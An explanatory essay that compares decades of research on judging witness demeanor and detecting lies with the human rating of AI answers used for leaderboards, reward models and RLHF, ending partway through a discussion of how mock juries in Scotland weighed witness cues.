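# Demeanor Evidence Research and Human Ratings of AI Answers

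## What is demeanor evidence, and what does a rater of AI answers do?

Demeanor evidence is the information about a witness's truthfulness that judges and jurors get from how the witness looks, sounds and behaves, apart from the words of the testimony. Common-law courts have long treated it as part of the evidence, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether people can use it to tell truth from lies. Raters score or compare the answers of AI models, and AI companies use these ratings to rank and train the models. Like jurors, raters often have to decide whether to believe a fluent statement without having seen the facts behind it.

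### The witness in dark glasses

One night in June 1991, a gunman shot Tommy Villanueva in the back on a Bronx street. Tonita Sanchez, who had been leaning out of a first-floor window, became one of two key witnesses against Hector Morales. She wanted to testify at trial in sunglasses so dark that nobody could see her eyes. The judge told her to take them off because jurors could not evaluate her credibility without seeing her eyes. She refused, and after two recesses the judge gave way. The jury convicted Morales of manslaughter. He took his case as far as a federal appeals court, arguing that the glasses had violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him.

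He lost. Writing for the appeals court in *Morales v. Artuz*, Newman (2002) reasoned that the jurors had missed very little. They could still hear Sanchez's delivery, notice any nervousness and watch her body language. They could also judge the substance of her testimony by considering what she had been in a position to see, whether her account was consistent and whether she had a motive to lie. But everyone in the case, including the trial judge, assumed that seeing a witness helps in judging truth. Newman accepted that assumption only for the sake of argument, calling it "grounded perhaps more on tradition than on empirical data."

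The usual definition of demeanor comes from an older case in the same court, *Dyer v. MacDougall* (Hand, 1952), which described it as the "carriage, behavior, bearing, manner and appearance" of a witness and held that it is part of the evidence. In this slander suit, every available witness denied that anyone had spoken the slanders. Hand accepted that a witness might, in theory, deny something with such discomfort or defiance that a jury would conclude the opposite was true. He still ruled against the plaintiff, because demeanor can no longer be observed once the witness leaves the stand, and an appeals court could not check whether the jury had interpreted it sensibly.

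Several parts of the legal system rely on the premise. In *Human Lie Detectors*, Welty gives examples from North Carolina: the standard instructions direct jurors to consider a witness's "manner and appearance," appeals courts defer to trial judges who watched the testimony, and a police officer's impression that a suspect looked nervous can help justify a detention. Welty also calls the premise mostly false. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) put average lie-detection accuracy across hundreds of experiments at 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

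### The rater's task

A rater usually sees a prompt (the question or instruction that a user might type) and one or more answers to it. In the simplest task, the rater gives each answer a single score. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Error marking is a narrower task in which the rater records whether each fault on a list is present.

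For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, to rate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of which AI models had written. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they felt were important. A different group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contained a factual error, contradicted itself, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request. Raters in both groups saw two texts at a time. The researchers collected four ratings of each text, then averaged the overall scores and took the most common answer on each error. They gathered 4,440 annotations of 900 texts.

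They also planted some answers written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But the raters agreed more on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement) than on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). A rater can recognize a refusal just by reading the answer, but has to know the subject or look it up to find a factual error.

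Hosking and colleagues point out that a single score leaves out the reasons behind it. A 4 might mean that the rater checked the facts and found a small slip, or that the answer read well and the rater checked nothing. In pairwise comparison, if both answers are wrong and the form offers no way to reject both, the rater still picks a winner, and the data record a wrong answer as the better one. Whoever uses the rating later sees the result but not what produced it, a problem similar to Hand's difficulty with the vanished demeanor.

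### From ratings to rankings and training

Public leaderboards rank AI models, often by turning many pairwise comparisons into one number per model. A common method is the Elo system, which comes from chess. If model A's rating exceeds model B's by *d* points, the conventional formula puts the chance that a judge prefers A's answer at

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1853 and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, has 1723. With that 130-point gap, a judge would be expected to prefer the newer model's work about 68 percent of the time. The gap measures correctness only to the extent that judges prefer correct work.

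Training uses the same kind of data in a different way. Developers take a large set of comparisons and train a reward model, a separate AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts how people would rate it. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

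fits the choices that the raters made. Apart from the scale, this is the Elo formula, applied to single answers instead of whole models. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the first model toward answers that score well. The method is attractive because this cycle can run far more often than human raters could keep up with. But a habit the raters share, such as a liking for long answers, can become part of the target even if nobody intends it. If length helps predict which answers raters choose, a reward model that fits their choices well will reward length.

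### Where people still do the judging in 2026

Leading laboratories still use human ratings, now alongside other kinds of grading. In its September 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and Google lists the same category for its Gemma 4 models. OpenAI is less specific about GPT-5.6, whose training data include information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate," which could include ratings.

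These descriptions are a sentence or two long and give no proportions, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the training signal comes from people. Disclosure is generally limited. The *Google Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed."

Capability testing has moved further from human raters. Many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's system card need no reader. In Toolathlon Verified, a model works through 108 office and shopping tasks in real applications, and a program then checks whether the files and records changed as they should. The model's description of its work doesn't affect the result, however persuasive it is. AI graders handle tasks that a program cannot check so directly. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, a Claude model marks legal documents against a rubric, a list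 of specific criteria written by human experts. The median task has 56 criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.8 percent of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 19.1 percent of tasks, so much of its legal work was nearly right but incomplete, and a busy reader could easily mistake it for finished work.

Some of the newest tests keep the pairwise format but use different judges. AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, uses a panel of AI models to compare the results of simulated multi-week projects. Anthropic describes the comparisons in GDPval-AA v2 as blind but doesn't specify whether people or models make them.

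People still rate AI answers when the stakes are high and there is no answer key. To estimate how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic had specialists work with it and rate its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. So experts using the same written scale can disagree about a model almost as widely as the scale allows.

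Automatic grading methods also depend on human judgment. Experts write the rubrics that AI graders apply, and when developers train a model to write the rubrics, they may train it on human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which deals with grading long research reports, used human preference as the main training reward and an AI's assessment of quality only as an auxiliary one. So if human raters favor polish, replacing them with an AI grader does not necessarily remove that preference.

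### Cues and how people use them

A cue is any observable feature of a message or speaker that a judge may use to decide what to believe. A witness's averted eyes are a cue, and so is the number of details in the story. Written answers have style cues, such as length, headings, tone and assertiveness, which are features of how an answer reads rather than what it claims. Assertiveness is how certain an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Hedges such as "I think" or "possibly" lower it. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads or understands a message. Its effect is harder to notice, because a statement can feel true just because it is easy to process.

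Psychologists often study cues with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s. The Brunswik Society (2025) illustrates it with the weather. People can't observe tomorrow's weather, so they predict it from today's temperature and rainfall, which are imperfect signs. These signs act as a lens through which people view what they can't observe directly.

Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the truth, and cue reliance is how strongly people's judgments follow it. In Hartwig and Bond's example, liars tend to give fewer details than truthful speakers, with a correlation of −.20 between lying and the number of details. The correlation between people's judgments that someone is lying and the number of details is −.37. People are right to associate fewer details with lying, but their judgments are more strongly correlated with detail than lying itself is.

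The lens model also yields an equation for accuracy. Leaving aside a term for whatever a judge picks up beyond the listed cues, it runs:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

*R*ₑ is how well the cues together predict the truth, *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge follows the cues, and *G* is how closely the judge's weighting of them matches the best weighting. If the cues predict the truth with a correlation of only 0.3, a judge who weights them perfectly and consistently will reach an accuracy of 0.3. If *G* drops to 0.5, accuracy falls to 0.15. Training can improve the judge's weighting, but accuracy can rise above 0.3 only if the judge has more predictive cues to work with.

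### Mistakes that an accuracy figure hides

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages true more often than they are. For example, an observer might hear 100 statements, half of them lies, and believe 60. If 32 of the believed statements are true and 28 are lies, the observer has also rejected 22 lies and so judged 54 statements correctly, close to the average in the experiments. The false acceptance rate, the share of false statements accepted, is 28 out of 50, or 56 percent.

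The two figures can differ by much more. A rater who approves all of 100 AI answers, 90 of which are right, is 90 percent accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent. As models make fewer mistakes, a rater who has stopped checking and approves everything will score higher on accuracy.

Leaning toward belief can be reasonable. In an account called the Adaptive Lie Detector, Street argues that people make informed judgments suited to their context when few signs reliably distinguish lies from truth. On that view, someone who mostly hears the truth does well to expect it, but the same expectation can mislead them in a setting where lies are more common.

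Calibration is how closely a speaker's expressed confidence, whether the speaker is a person or a model, matches how often the speaker is right. If a model says it is "90 percent sure" of each of 100 answers and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If 60 are correct, it is overconfident. Nobody can tell which from a single answer, because it reads the same in either case. A rater would need a record of many answers and whether each was correct. Raters don't have that record, and neither does a juror who meets a witness once.

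### A visible manner and a hidden truth

The jurors in the Morales case could not see the Bronx street shooting for themselves. A rater with time and some knowledge of the field may be able to check an AI model's account of a drug interaction or a point of tax law, but the answer itself does not show whether it is correct. Both jurors and raters can immediately and easily observe the manner of the message.

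Manner is also ambiguous. Newman quotes an English judge, Sir Brian MacKenna, who wondered whether a hesitant witness was being careful or was "taking time to fabricate." A rater has a similar problem with a hedged answer, which may come from a model that tracks its own uncertainty or from one with little useful information to give.

The resemblance raises two questions. The first is whether the findings about witnesses apply to raters. Most of the experiments concern deliberate liars whom the judge can see or hear, while an AI model can be wrong without any intent to deceive, and its raters mostly read text. The second is which procedures make ratings depend less on style. Evaluators can hide style from the rater, or correct for it afterwards through style adjustment, which uses existing ratings to estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and format. They can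 also replace the overall verdict with a rubric, or give raters resources beyond the answer itself, such as expert knowledge, time to check, search tools or an opposing argument.

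## How well can people tell truth from lies by watching and listening?

People who watch and listen to a stranger are only slightly better than a coin toss at judging whether the stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages, and found an average accuracy of 54 percent. The judges recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

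### What the judges had to do

In a typical experiment, 16 speakers each gave one message lasting just under a minute, and about 41 judges decided which messages were lies. The judges were mostly college students who did not know the speakers, and in most studies they could both see and hear them. Bond and DePaulo left out any study that trained its judges or gave them an aid such as a polygraph or a scoring system. The 54 percent therefore measures how accurately people judge a stranger's statement when they hear it once and cannot look anything up.

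Results varied little from study to study. Across 292 groups of judges, the best group averaged 73 percent correct and the worst 31 percent, but fewer than one group in seven exceeded 60 percent. The extreme results came from studies with few judgments. In the study with the most, 161 people made 10,304 judgments and got 54.3 percent right. Selective publication doesn't explain the average, because the 73 unpublished documents gave nearly the same accuracy as the published ones.

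Bond and DePaulo write that researchers have repeatedly blamed the low figure on a flaw in earlier methods and tried to correct it. Occasionally one finds accuracy of about 70 percent and announces a discovery, but Bond and DePaulo attribute most of these results to chance. *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a separate meta-analysis of 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements, reports the same average of 54 percent. The adults correctly judged 63.8 percent of truths and 47.5 percent of lies.

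Still, the judges had some ability to tell truths from lies. They called about 61 percent of truths true and about 52 percent of lies true, a gap of nine points. Psychologists often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. Here *d* is about 0.40, and Bond and DePaulo point out that this is larger than about 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. The gap shows up consistently when many judgments are averaged, but it is very little help to someone judging a single witness.

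### When most statements are true

Most of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. Outside the laboratory the mix is usually different, and it changes what a verdict is worth. If *p* is the share of statements that are true, and judges keep the hit rates from the experiments, then

accuracy = 0.61 × *p* + 0.47 × (1 − *p*).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are true and 100 are lies. The judges accept 549 of the truths and catch 47 of the lies, so they are right 596 times, or about 60 percent. Someone who believed all 1,000 statements would be right 90 percent of the time. The judges call 398 statements false, but 351 of those are true and only 47, about 12 percent, are lies.

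A verdict of "false" is weak evidence that a statement is a lie. Judges give it to 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truths, so a lie is only about 1.2 times as likely as a truth to receive it. If 10 percent of statements are lies, about 12 percent of the "false" verdicts would be right. With an even mix of truths and lies, equally skilled judges would be right in about 55 percent of their "false" verdicts.

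This point is central to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. The theory holds that people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. This usually works well because most communication is honest. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect (people's higher accuracy on truths than on lies), and the implications of using equal numbers of truths and lies in nearly every experiment.

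Truth bias looks harmless when half the messages are true and half are lies, because it barely changes average accuracy. When a judge becomes more trusting, accuracy on truths rises and accuracy on lies falls by a similar amount. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the share of messages that a group believed had practically no relation to the share it judged correctly (*r* = −.008). Groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths. The groups therefore differed much more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell truths from lies.

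The worked example assumes that judges are equally suspicious whatever the mix of truths and lies, which Bond and DePaulo recognize is unlikely. People have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars can choose to lie where people are trusting. Laboratory figures may also understate everyday trust, because an experiment forces people to consider whether each message is a lie. Even in experiments, judges who were talking with the speaker called the speaker truthful about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for judges who watched a speaker talk with someone else.

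### Weak cues or poor judges?

Accuracy could be low because lying leaves few signs, or because people look for the wrong ones. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) examined the first possibility by combining 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Many of the cues had only a weak link to lying, or no clear link. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories, made a worse impression and were more tense. Their stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, so a smooth account is not a sign of honesty.

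People hold mistaken beliefs about these cues. In a survey of 58 countries, looking away was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Yet in 32 studies the correlation between lying and eye contact was zero. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people about 17 features of what a speaker says, such as coherence and amount of detail. On average, they were right about 5.5 of the features. About 60 percent thought that liars correct themselves more often than truth-tellers, although earlier research has found the reverse.

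But people's beliefs about lying poorly predict how they judge it. Hartwig and Bond measured which features of a speaker correlated with being judged a liar, across 153 sets of speakers. Eye contact mattered much less than people claim. The table gives some of their correlations. A negative number in the middle column means that speakers show less of the feature when they lie. In the last column, it means that judges are more likely to think speakers are lying when they show less of the feature.

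| Feature of the speaker or story | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Nervousness | .12 | .30 |
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | .43 |
| Plausibility | −.11 | −.47 |
| Cooperativeness | −.32 | −.41 |
| Competence | −.02 | −.59 |

The strongest correlation in the analysis was between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar (*r* = .59). Speakers who seemed incompetent were hardly any more likely to be lying, so an honest witness who comes across as awkward risks being disbelieved. The first finding covers 536 speakers in six samples, but the second covers only 90 speakers in three, so the analysis could have missed a modest link between seeming incompetent and lying.

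Competence is an unusual case. Across the 57 cues Hartwig and Bond could compare, the features that went with lying were mostly the ones that judges treated as signs of lying. The correlation between how cues related to actual lying and how they related to judgments of lying was .59. It rose to .72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both relationships on the same speakers. No cue reliably indicated truth while judges took it as a sign of lying.

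The cues correlated more strongly with judges' verdicts than with lying. The average correlation, ignoring direction, was .25 for verdicts and .09 for lying. Much of this apparent overreliance on the cues would occur even with sensible judges. For example, if someone forecasts rain using only a barometer, the forecasts will match the barometer perfectly, although the rain won't. When Hartwig and Bond scaled down the verdict correlations to allow for the general difference in size, the correlations with verdicts and lying still differed significantly for only one cue, arm movements.

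Their main result applies the lens-model equation, *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ, to lie detection. With accuracy as a correlation between lying and being judged a liar, the averages for the match in weighting, the strength of the cues and the judge's consistency, in that order, gave:

.21 = .93 × .36 × .63

The weakest factor is how well the cues predict lying, at .36. If judges weighted the cues perfectly and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If lying were as predictable as what people judge in other lens-model research, where the average is .80, the same judges would reach about .47. Hartwig and Bond conclude that lie detection will improve more from questioning that makes liars and truth-tellers behave differently than from training judges on which cues to watch.

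The .93 deserves some caution because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it in individual studies and instead divided the average accuracy by the other two averages. This assumes that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. If the two are as strongly related as they typically are in other fields, the match falls to between .73 and .86. Judges would then have more to gain from weighting the cues better, but weak cues would still be the larger problem.

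*Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that selective publication, small numbers of estimates and studies with too few participants may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects for cues to deception. If the .36 is inflated and the true figure is, for instance, .30, the equation would require a match of 1.11. No correlation can exceed 1, so the judges would have to be picking up something that researchers have not listed as a cue. Weaker cues would still strengthen the main explanation for low accuracy, since they would give judges even less information.

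Bogaard and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing the right cues helps little. Participants with more correct beliefs gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements (*r* = .14), but their ratings of lies were no more accurate (*r* = .01). Participants answered the questions about cues just before they judged the statements, which should have made it easier to apply what they knew.

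### Confidence, individuals and professionals

People's confidence in their judgments of whether someone is lying has little relation to their accuracy. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) reports an average correlation of .04 across 18 independent samples, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More confident judges tended to call messages true, whether or not they were. Judges also felt more confident when the message really was true, so their confidence may have contained a little information. The meta-analysis of adults judging children found a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy, but neither result would justify a court or an employer trusting a judgment because the person making it feels certain.

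In a 2008 analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. A single test can make some people look skilled by chance. If 41 people guess at random whether each of 16 messages is a lie, one or two of them will probably get at least 12 (75 percent) right. Only a second test with new speakers could show whether such a score reflects skill.

Professional experience makes little difference. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. The best evidence comes from 20 comparisons in which these experts and non-experts judged the same messages. The experts did very slightly worse (*d* = −0.025), a difference easily explained by chance. Across all the studies, experts averaged 54.5 percent and non-experts 53.3 percent, but that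 advantage disappeared after adjustment for differences between the studies. Experts were somewhat more suspicious, calling about 52 percent of messages true, compared with 56 percent for non-experts. When most speakers are honest, this extra suspicion leads to more false accusations.

Bond and DePaulo found a few conditions that improved accuracy by a few points. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for judges who had not. Lies were also a little easier to detect when the speaker had no time to prepare, but a witness at trial has usually had months.

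### Seeing, hearing and reading

People judge lies more accurately from a transcript than from a silent video, as one might expect if most visible behavior is a weak sign of lying, but a transcript has no significant advantage over a video with sound. Bond and DePaulo collected 50 studies that had presented the same messages in different forms. Judges who saw a silent picture did worse than judges who read a transcript (*d* = −0.28), and the gap was larger between them and judges who heard the speaker, with or without a picture. Accuracy did not differ significantly among judges who had sound alone, sound and picture, or only a transcript.

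People tell truth from lies better with transcripts than with silent video, but not reliably better than with video that has sound, which is closer to what a juror gets from a witness. The words seem to contain most of the useful information, and judges who have them lose little without the picture. Judges also found speakers less honest in silent video, calling 52 percent of those messages true, compared with 59 percent when they had only the sound. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as tormented and fidgeting, and that they rely on this mainly visual stereotype most when they have only the picture.

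Later experiments have not settled whether seeing a speaker makes people worse at detecting lies when they can also hear the speaker. Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, used 20 televised appeals for a missing relative's return or for information about them. Ten of the speakers were sincere, and overwhelming evidence showed that the other ten had murdered the relative. The researchers gave 231 students the appeals as transcripts, sound, silent video or video with sound. They expected the transcript and sound-only groups to be the most accurate, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

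People who read the transcript made different kinds of mistakes because they were more trusting. They correctly believed 63 percent of the sincere appeals, compared with 52 or 53 percent in the other groups, but they recognized only 45 percent of the murderers' appeals as lies, compared with 51 to 53 percent in the other groups. It is uncertain whether transcripts generally make people more or less trusting, since in Bond and DePaulo's few comparisons speakers seemed less truthful in transcripts than in video with sound.

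Bogaard and colleagues tested the question again using accounts of bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime. Fourteen speakers each gave one true account and one invented one, which the researchers could verify because the research assistants knew the speakers personally. Each participant judged four true and four invented accounts from different speakers in one medium, either audio, transcript or video with sound. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the video group would do worst. Medium did not significantly affect accuracy or credibility ratings on a 10-point scale.

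| What the judge received | Bond and DePaulo | Evanoff and colleagues | Bogaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.0% | not tested |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 51.2% | 47.4% |
| Transcript | no percentage given | 54.1% | 49.1% |

The figures are percentages of messages judged correctly. The last column averages the accuracy for truths and lies, which participants saw in equal numbers.

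The 2026 result is weaker evidence against an effect of medium than it first appears. Participants in all three groups performed at or slightly below chance, and on average they rated the lies as marginally more credible than the truths (6.05 versus 5.95). If people cannot tell truths from lies in any medium, the experiment has little chance of showing that one medium makes it harder. The statements averaged about a minute and a half, which Bogaard and colleagues note may have given visual distractions little time to have an effect. The study was also too small to rule out differences of two or three points, and the other two columns contain only differences of that size.

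Other studies conflict. Bogaard and colleagues cite an experiment on true and false confessions in which people did worst with picture and sound together, as they had expected. Evanoff and colleagues cite one in which people were most accurate with sound alone and least accurate with transcripts. The safest reading is that hiding the speaker's face changes accuracy by a few points at most when the words remain available. Raters of AI answers mostly read, and having only the text does not appear to put them at a disadvantage compared with someone watching a witness, but it doesn't solve the problem of low accuracy either.

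### Lies with something at stake

The most common objection to this research is that laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about a film for course credit has little to fear, while a defendant or witness may have a great deal. When the stakes are high, strong emotion and the effort of keeping a story straight might produce signs that ordinary experiments never capture. *Cues to deception* offers some support for this, reporting larger differences between liars and truth-tellers when speakers had a reason to succeed, especially when the reason concerned their identity or self-image instead of money.

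In 20 studies that deliberately varied speakers' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that judges could separate truths from lies a little better when the speakers were motivated (*d* = 0.17). When they compared studies with motivated speakers to studies without, accuracy was almost identical, at 53.9 and 53.4 percent. Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. Judges watching silent video believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers but only 47 percent of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo argue that the fear of not being believed makes people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. If so, high stakes could make honest witnesses less likely to be believed.

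The murderers' appeals are a more direct test, because few lies carry higher stakes. The students in Evanoff and colleagues' experiment were right 52.5 percent of the time, recognizing 55 percent of the sincere appeals and 50 percent of the false ones. This low accuracy is hard to attribute to trivial lies, but the clips averaged only 17 seconds, and a longer appeal might have revealed more.

Evanoff and colleagues also asked about the students' emotional reactions, on the theory that people may sense a lie without being able to identify it. They conclude that the students unconsciously distinguished liars from truth-tellers, but the evidence for this is weak. Averaged over the four groups, none of the seven emotions they measured differed significantly between sincere and false appeals, though students who read the transcripts did report more sadness at the sincere ones.

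The strongest evidence that people can do better than chance comes from police officers. Evanoff and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Mann, Vrij and Bull in which officers watched recorded interviews with suspects and correctly judged about 65 percent of both truths and lies. They also cite a review of 31 groups of officers in eight countries, who detected 67 percent of high-stakes lies. An earlier study of police officers and high-stakes speakers found accuracy no better than chance. The higher figures may be due to the stakes or to the officers' familiarity with the kind of story suspects tell. The students who watched appeals lacked that familiarity, so comparing their results with the officers' cannot show which explanation is right.

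Even a judge with 65 percent accuracy would be wrong about most of the statements they call false when lies are uncommon. If 90 percent of statements are true and the judge is right about 65 percent of both truths and lies, only about 17 percent of the statements the judge calls false will be lies, up from 12 percent.

Bond and DePaulo's main reservation is that experiments give judges less information than people have outside the lab. Judges get one message, with most clues to motive removed, and must answer immediately. Assigning people to lie also removes any difference between habitually honest people and habitual liars. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they seldom mention the speaker's behavior at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

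## How have courts responded to the research?

Courts have mostly kept the rules that assume demeanor helps people judge honesty, although some senior judges now accept that it helps very little. The main change so far is that judges warn juries about relying on demeanor. There is little evidence that these warnings make verdicts more accurate. Live testimony also has purposes other than lie detection.

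### Where the law relies on demeanor

In *Mattox v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring prosecution witnesses to appear in person. The defendant can cross-examine them, and the jury can look at each one and "judge by his demeanor upon the stand" whether to believe the testimony. But the Court still allowed the jury to hear a transcript of earlier trial testimony from two witnesses who had died, so it did not treat seeing a witness as indispensable.

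The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court as proof that it was true. One traditional reason is that jurors cannot observe the original speaker. Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, finds the same premise behind the limits on using depositions (sworn testimony from before the trial) and appeals courts' deference to the judge or jury who saw the witness.

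In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a screen between a defendant and the two girls who accused him of sexual assault violated his right to confront them. The screen meant that the girls did not have to look at him. The jurors could see the girls throughout, so the ruling was not about jurors' ability to observe witnesses.

In *R. v. N.S.* (2012), a complainant in a Canadian sexual assault case wanted to testify in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes. Denault and Patterson (2020), in *Justice and Nonverbal Communication in a Post-pandemic World*, quote the Supreme Court of Canada's view that a covered face "may also impede credibility assessment" and deprive the cross-examiner of useful signals. The court told trial judges to weigh the witness's religious freedom against the fairness of each trial, rather than banning the niqab outright.

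Jury instructions often encourage jurors to consider demeanor. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025) note that Georgia's standard instructions direct jurors to consider a defendant's demeanor as evidence of criminal intent, which goes beyond deciding whom to believe. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Handle with care*, quote English guidance from 2020 that suggested warning jurors not to take so many notes that they miss a witness's manner.

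When appeal courts defer to a trial court's assessment of a witness, mistakes are hard to correct. In *Cox v R* (2023), a case from the Turks and Caicos Islands, the Privy Council deferred to the assessment of a witness's credibility at trial. *Credibility, demeanour, disclosure* (2023) notes that other circumstances supported that assessment, but describes a "residual feeling" in such cases that the assessment may have been wrong.

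Judges also have little reason to reveal which cues they used. *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* (Denault, 2020) cites a British Columbia judge who gave little weight to a man's testimony partly because he coughed, fidgeted and scratched his neck. Canadian judges do not have to mention such observations, so written judgments probably understate how often they influence decisions. American judges may even be reversed on appeal for being specific. In *Quercia v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court found reversible error because the trial judge had told jurors that a witness who wiped his hands was almost certainly lying.

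Timony (2000), in *Demeanor Credibility*, supports the use of demeanor but recommends that judges state a conclusion about the witness's behavior instead of describing physical details. Timony was then the chief administrative law judge at the Federal Trade Commission. The advice may protect a ruling on appeal, but it also makes the ruling harder to check. Research can show that looking away is a poor sign of lying, but a finding that a witness seemed "evasive" is much harder to test.

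### The scholarly attack

Wellborn treats the legal premise as a hypothesis and concludes that the experiments refute it. Wellborn considers four differences between trials and experiments: the other evidence in the case, cross-examination, group deliberation and witness preparation. Wellborn thinks none of these is likely to make demeanor more useful. For example, hostile questioning makes honest people look nervous, lawyers coach witnesses to look honest, and a juror who could spot liars would have trouble persuading eleven others to rely on that skill.

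An early experiment by William Marston, which Wellborn describes, recreated much of a trial. Two juries heard 12 witnesses in person, and two others received a transcript of the same testimony. The juries with the transcript reached more accurate and complete findings. One major reason was that both juries that heard the live testimony believed a dishonest witness who told an absurd story very confidently. Four juries and a single case are weak evidence for a general rule, and Bond and DePaulo's later comparison of transcripts to video with sound doesn't support Wellborn's conclusion that transcripts are "probably superior" to live testimony.

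Blumenthal (1993), in *A Wipe of the Hands, A Lick of the Lips*, compares the cues that accompany lying with those that people take for lying, and examines the law on confrontation in light of both. Standard instructions tell jurors to observe "the manner of the witness" without explaining what it can or can't reveal, and Bennett (2015), then a federal trial judge, writes that judges have done "virtually nothing" about the problem. The exception is eyewitness identification, where several state supreme courts have used psychological research to write better instructions. Bennett proposes a similar plain-English instruction on memory and demeanor for witnesses generally.

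Max Minzner took a more qualified position in 2008. As Chalmers and colleagues summarize it, people in experiments rely on demeanor because they have almost nothing else to go on. Jurors know more about the case and may rely on demeanor less. On this account, much of people's success in catching lies comes from context and assumptions about a witness's likely biases.

Some evidence supports this. Chalmers and colleagues cite a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where almost half of jurors' written questions were attempts to check one account against other information. In New Zealand, researchers interviewed 575 jurors from 48 criminal trials and found that most had assessed credibility carefully, although a minority had let discrepancies in the complainant's evidence outweigh everything else. However, in one American review of 1,350 wrongful convictions, false testimony played a part in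 51 percent. This shows that the additional context of a trial is sometimes not enough for juries to detect lies, but it can't show how often they fail, because the review covered only wrongful convictions.

### How 64 mock juries judged witnesses

Chalmers and colleagues listened to mock jurors discussing witnesses, which the law prevents researchers from doing with real Scottish juries. They recruited 863 people eligible for jury service and divided them into 64 juries. Half the juries watched a filmed assault trial and half watched a filmed rape trial. Each film lasted about an hour, with actors as witnesses and a real judge giving legal directions. The juries then deliberated for up to 90 minutes.

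The table shows how many juries raised each cue at least once.

| Cue | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) | All juries (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 | 56 |
| Consistency with other evidence | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Level of emotion | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Nervousness | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Confidence | 4 | 7 | 11 |
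| Hesitation | 6 | 5 | 11 |

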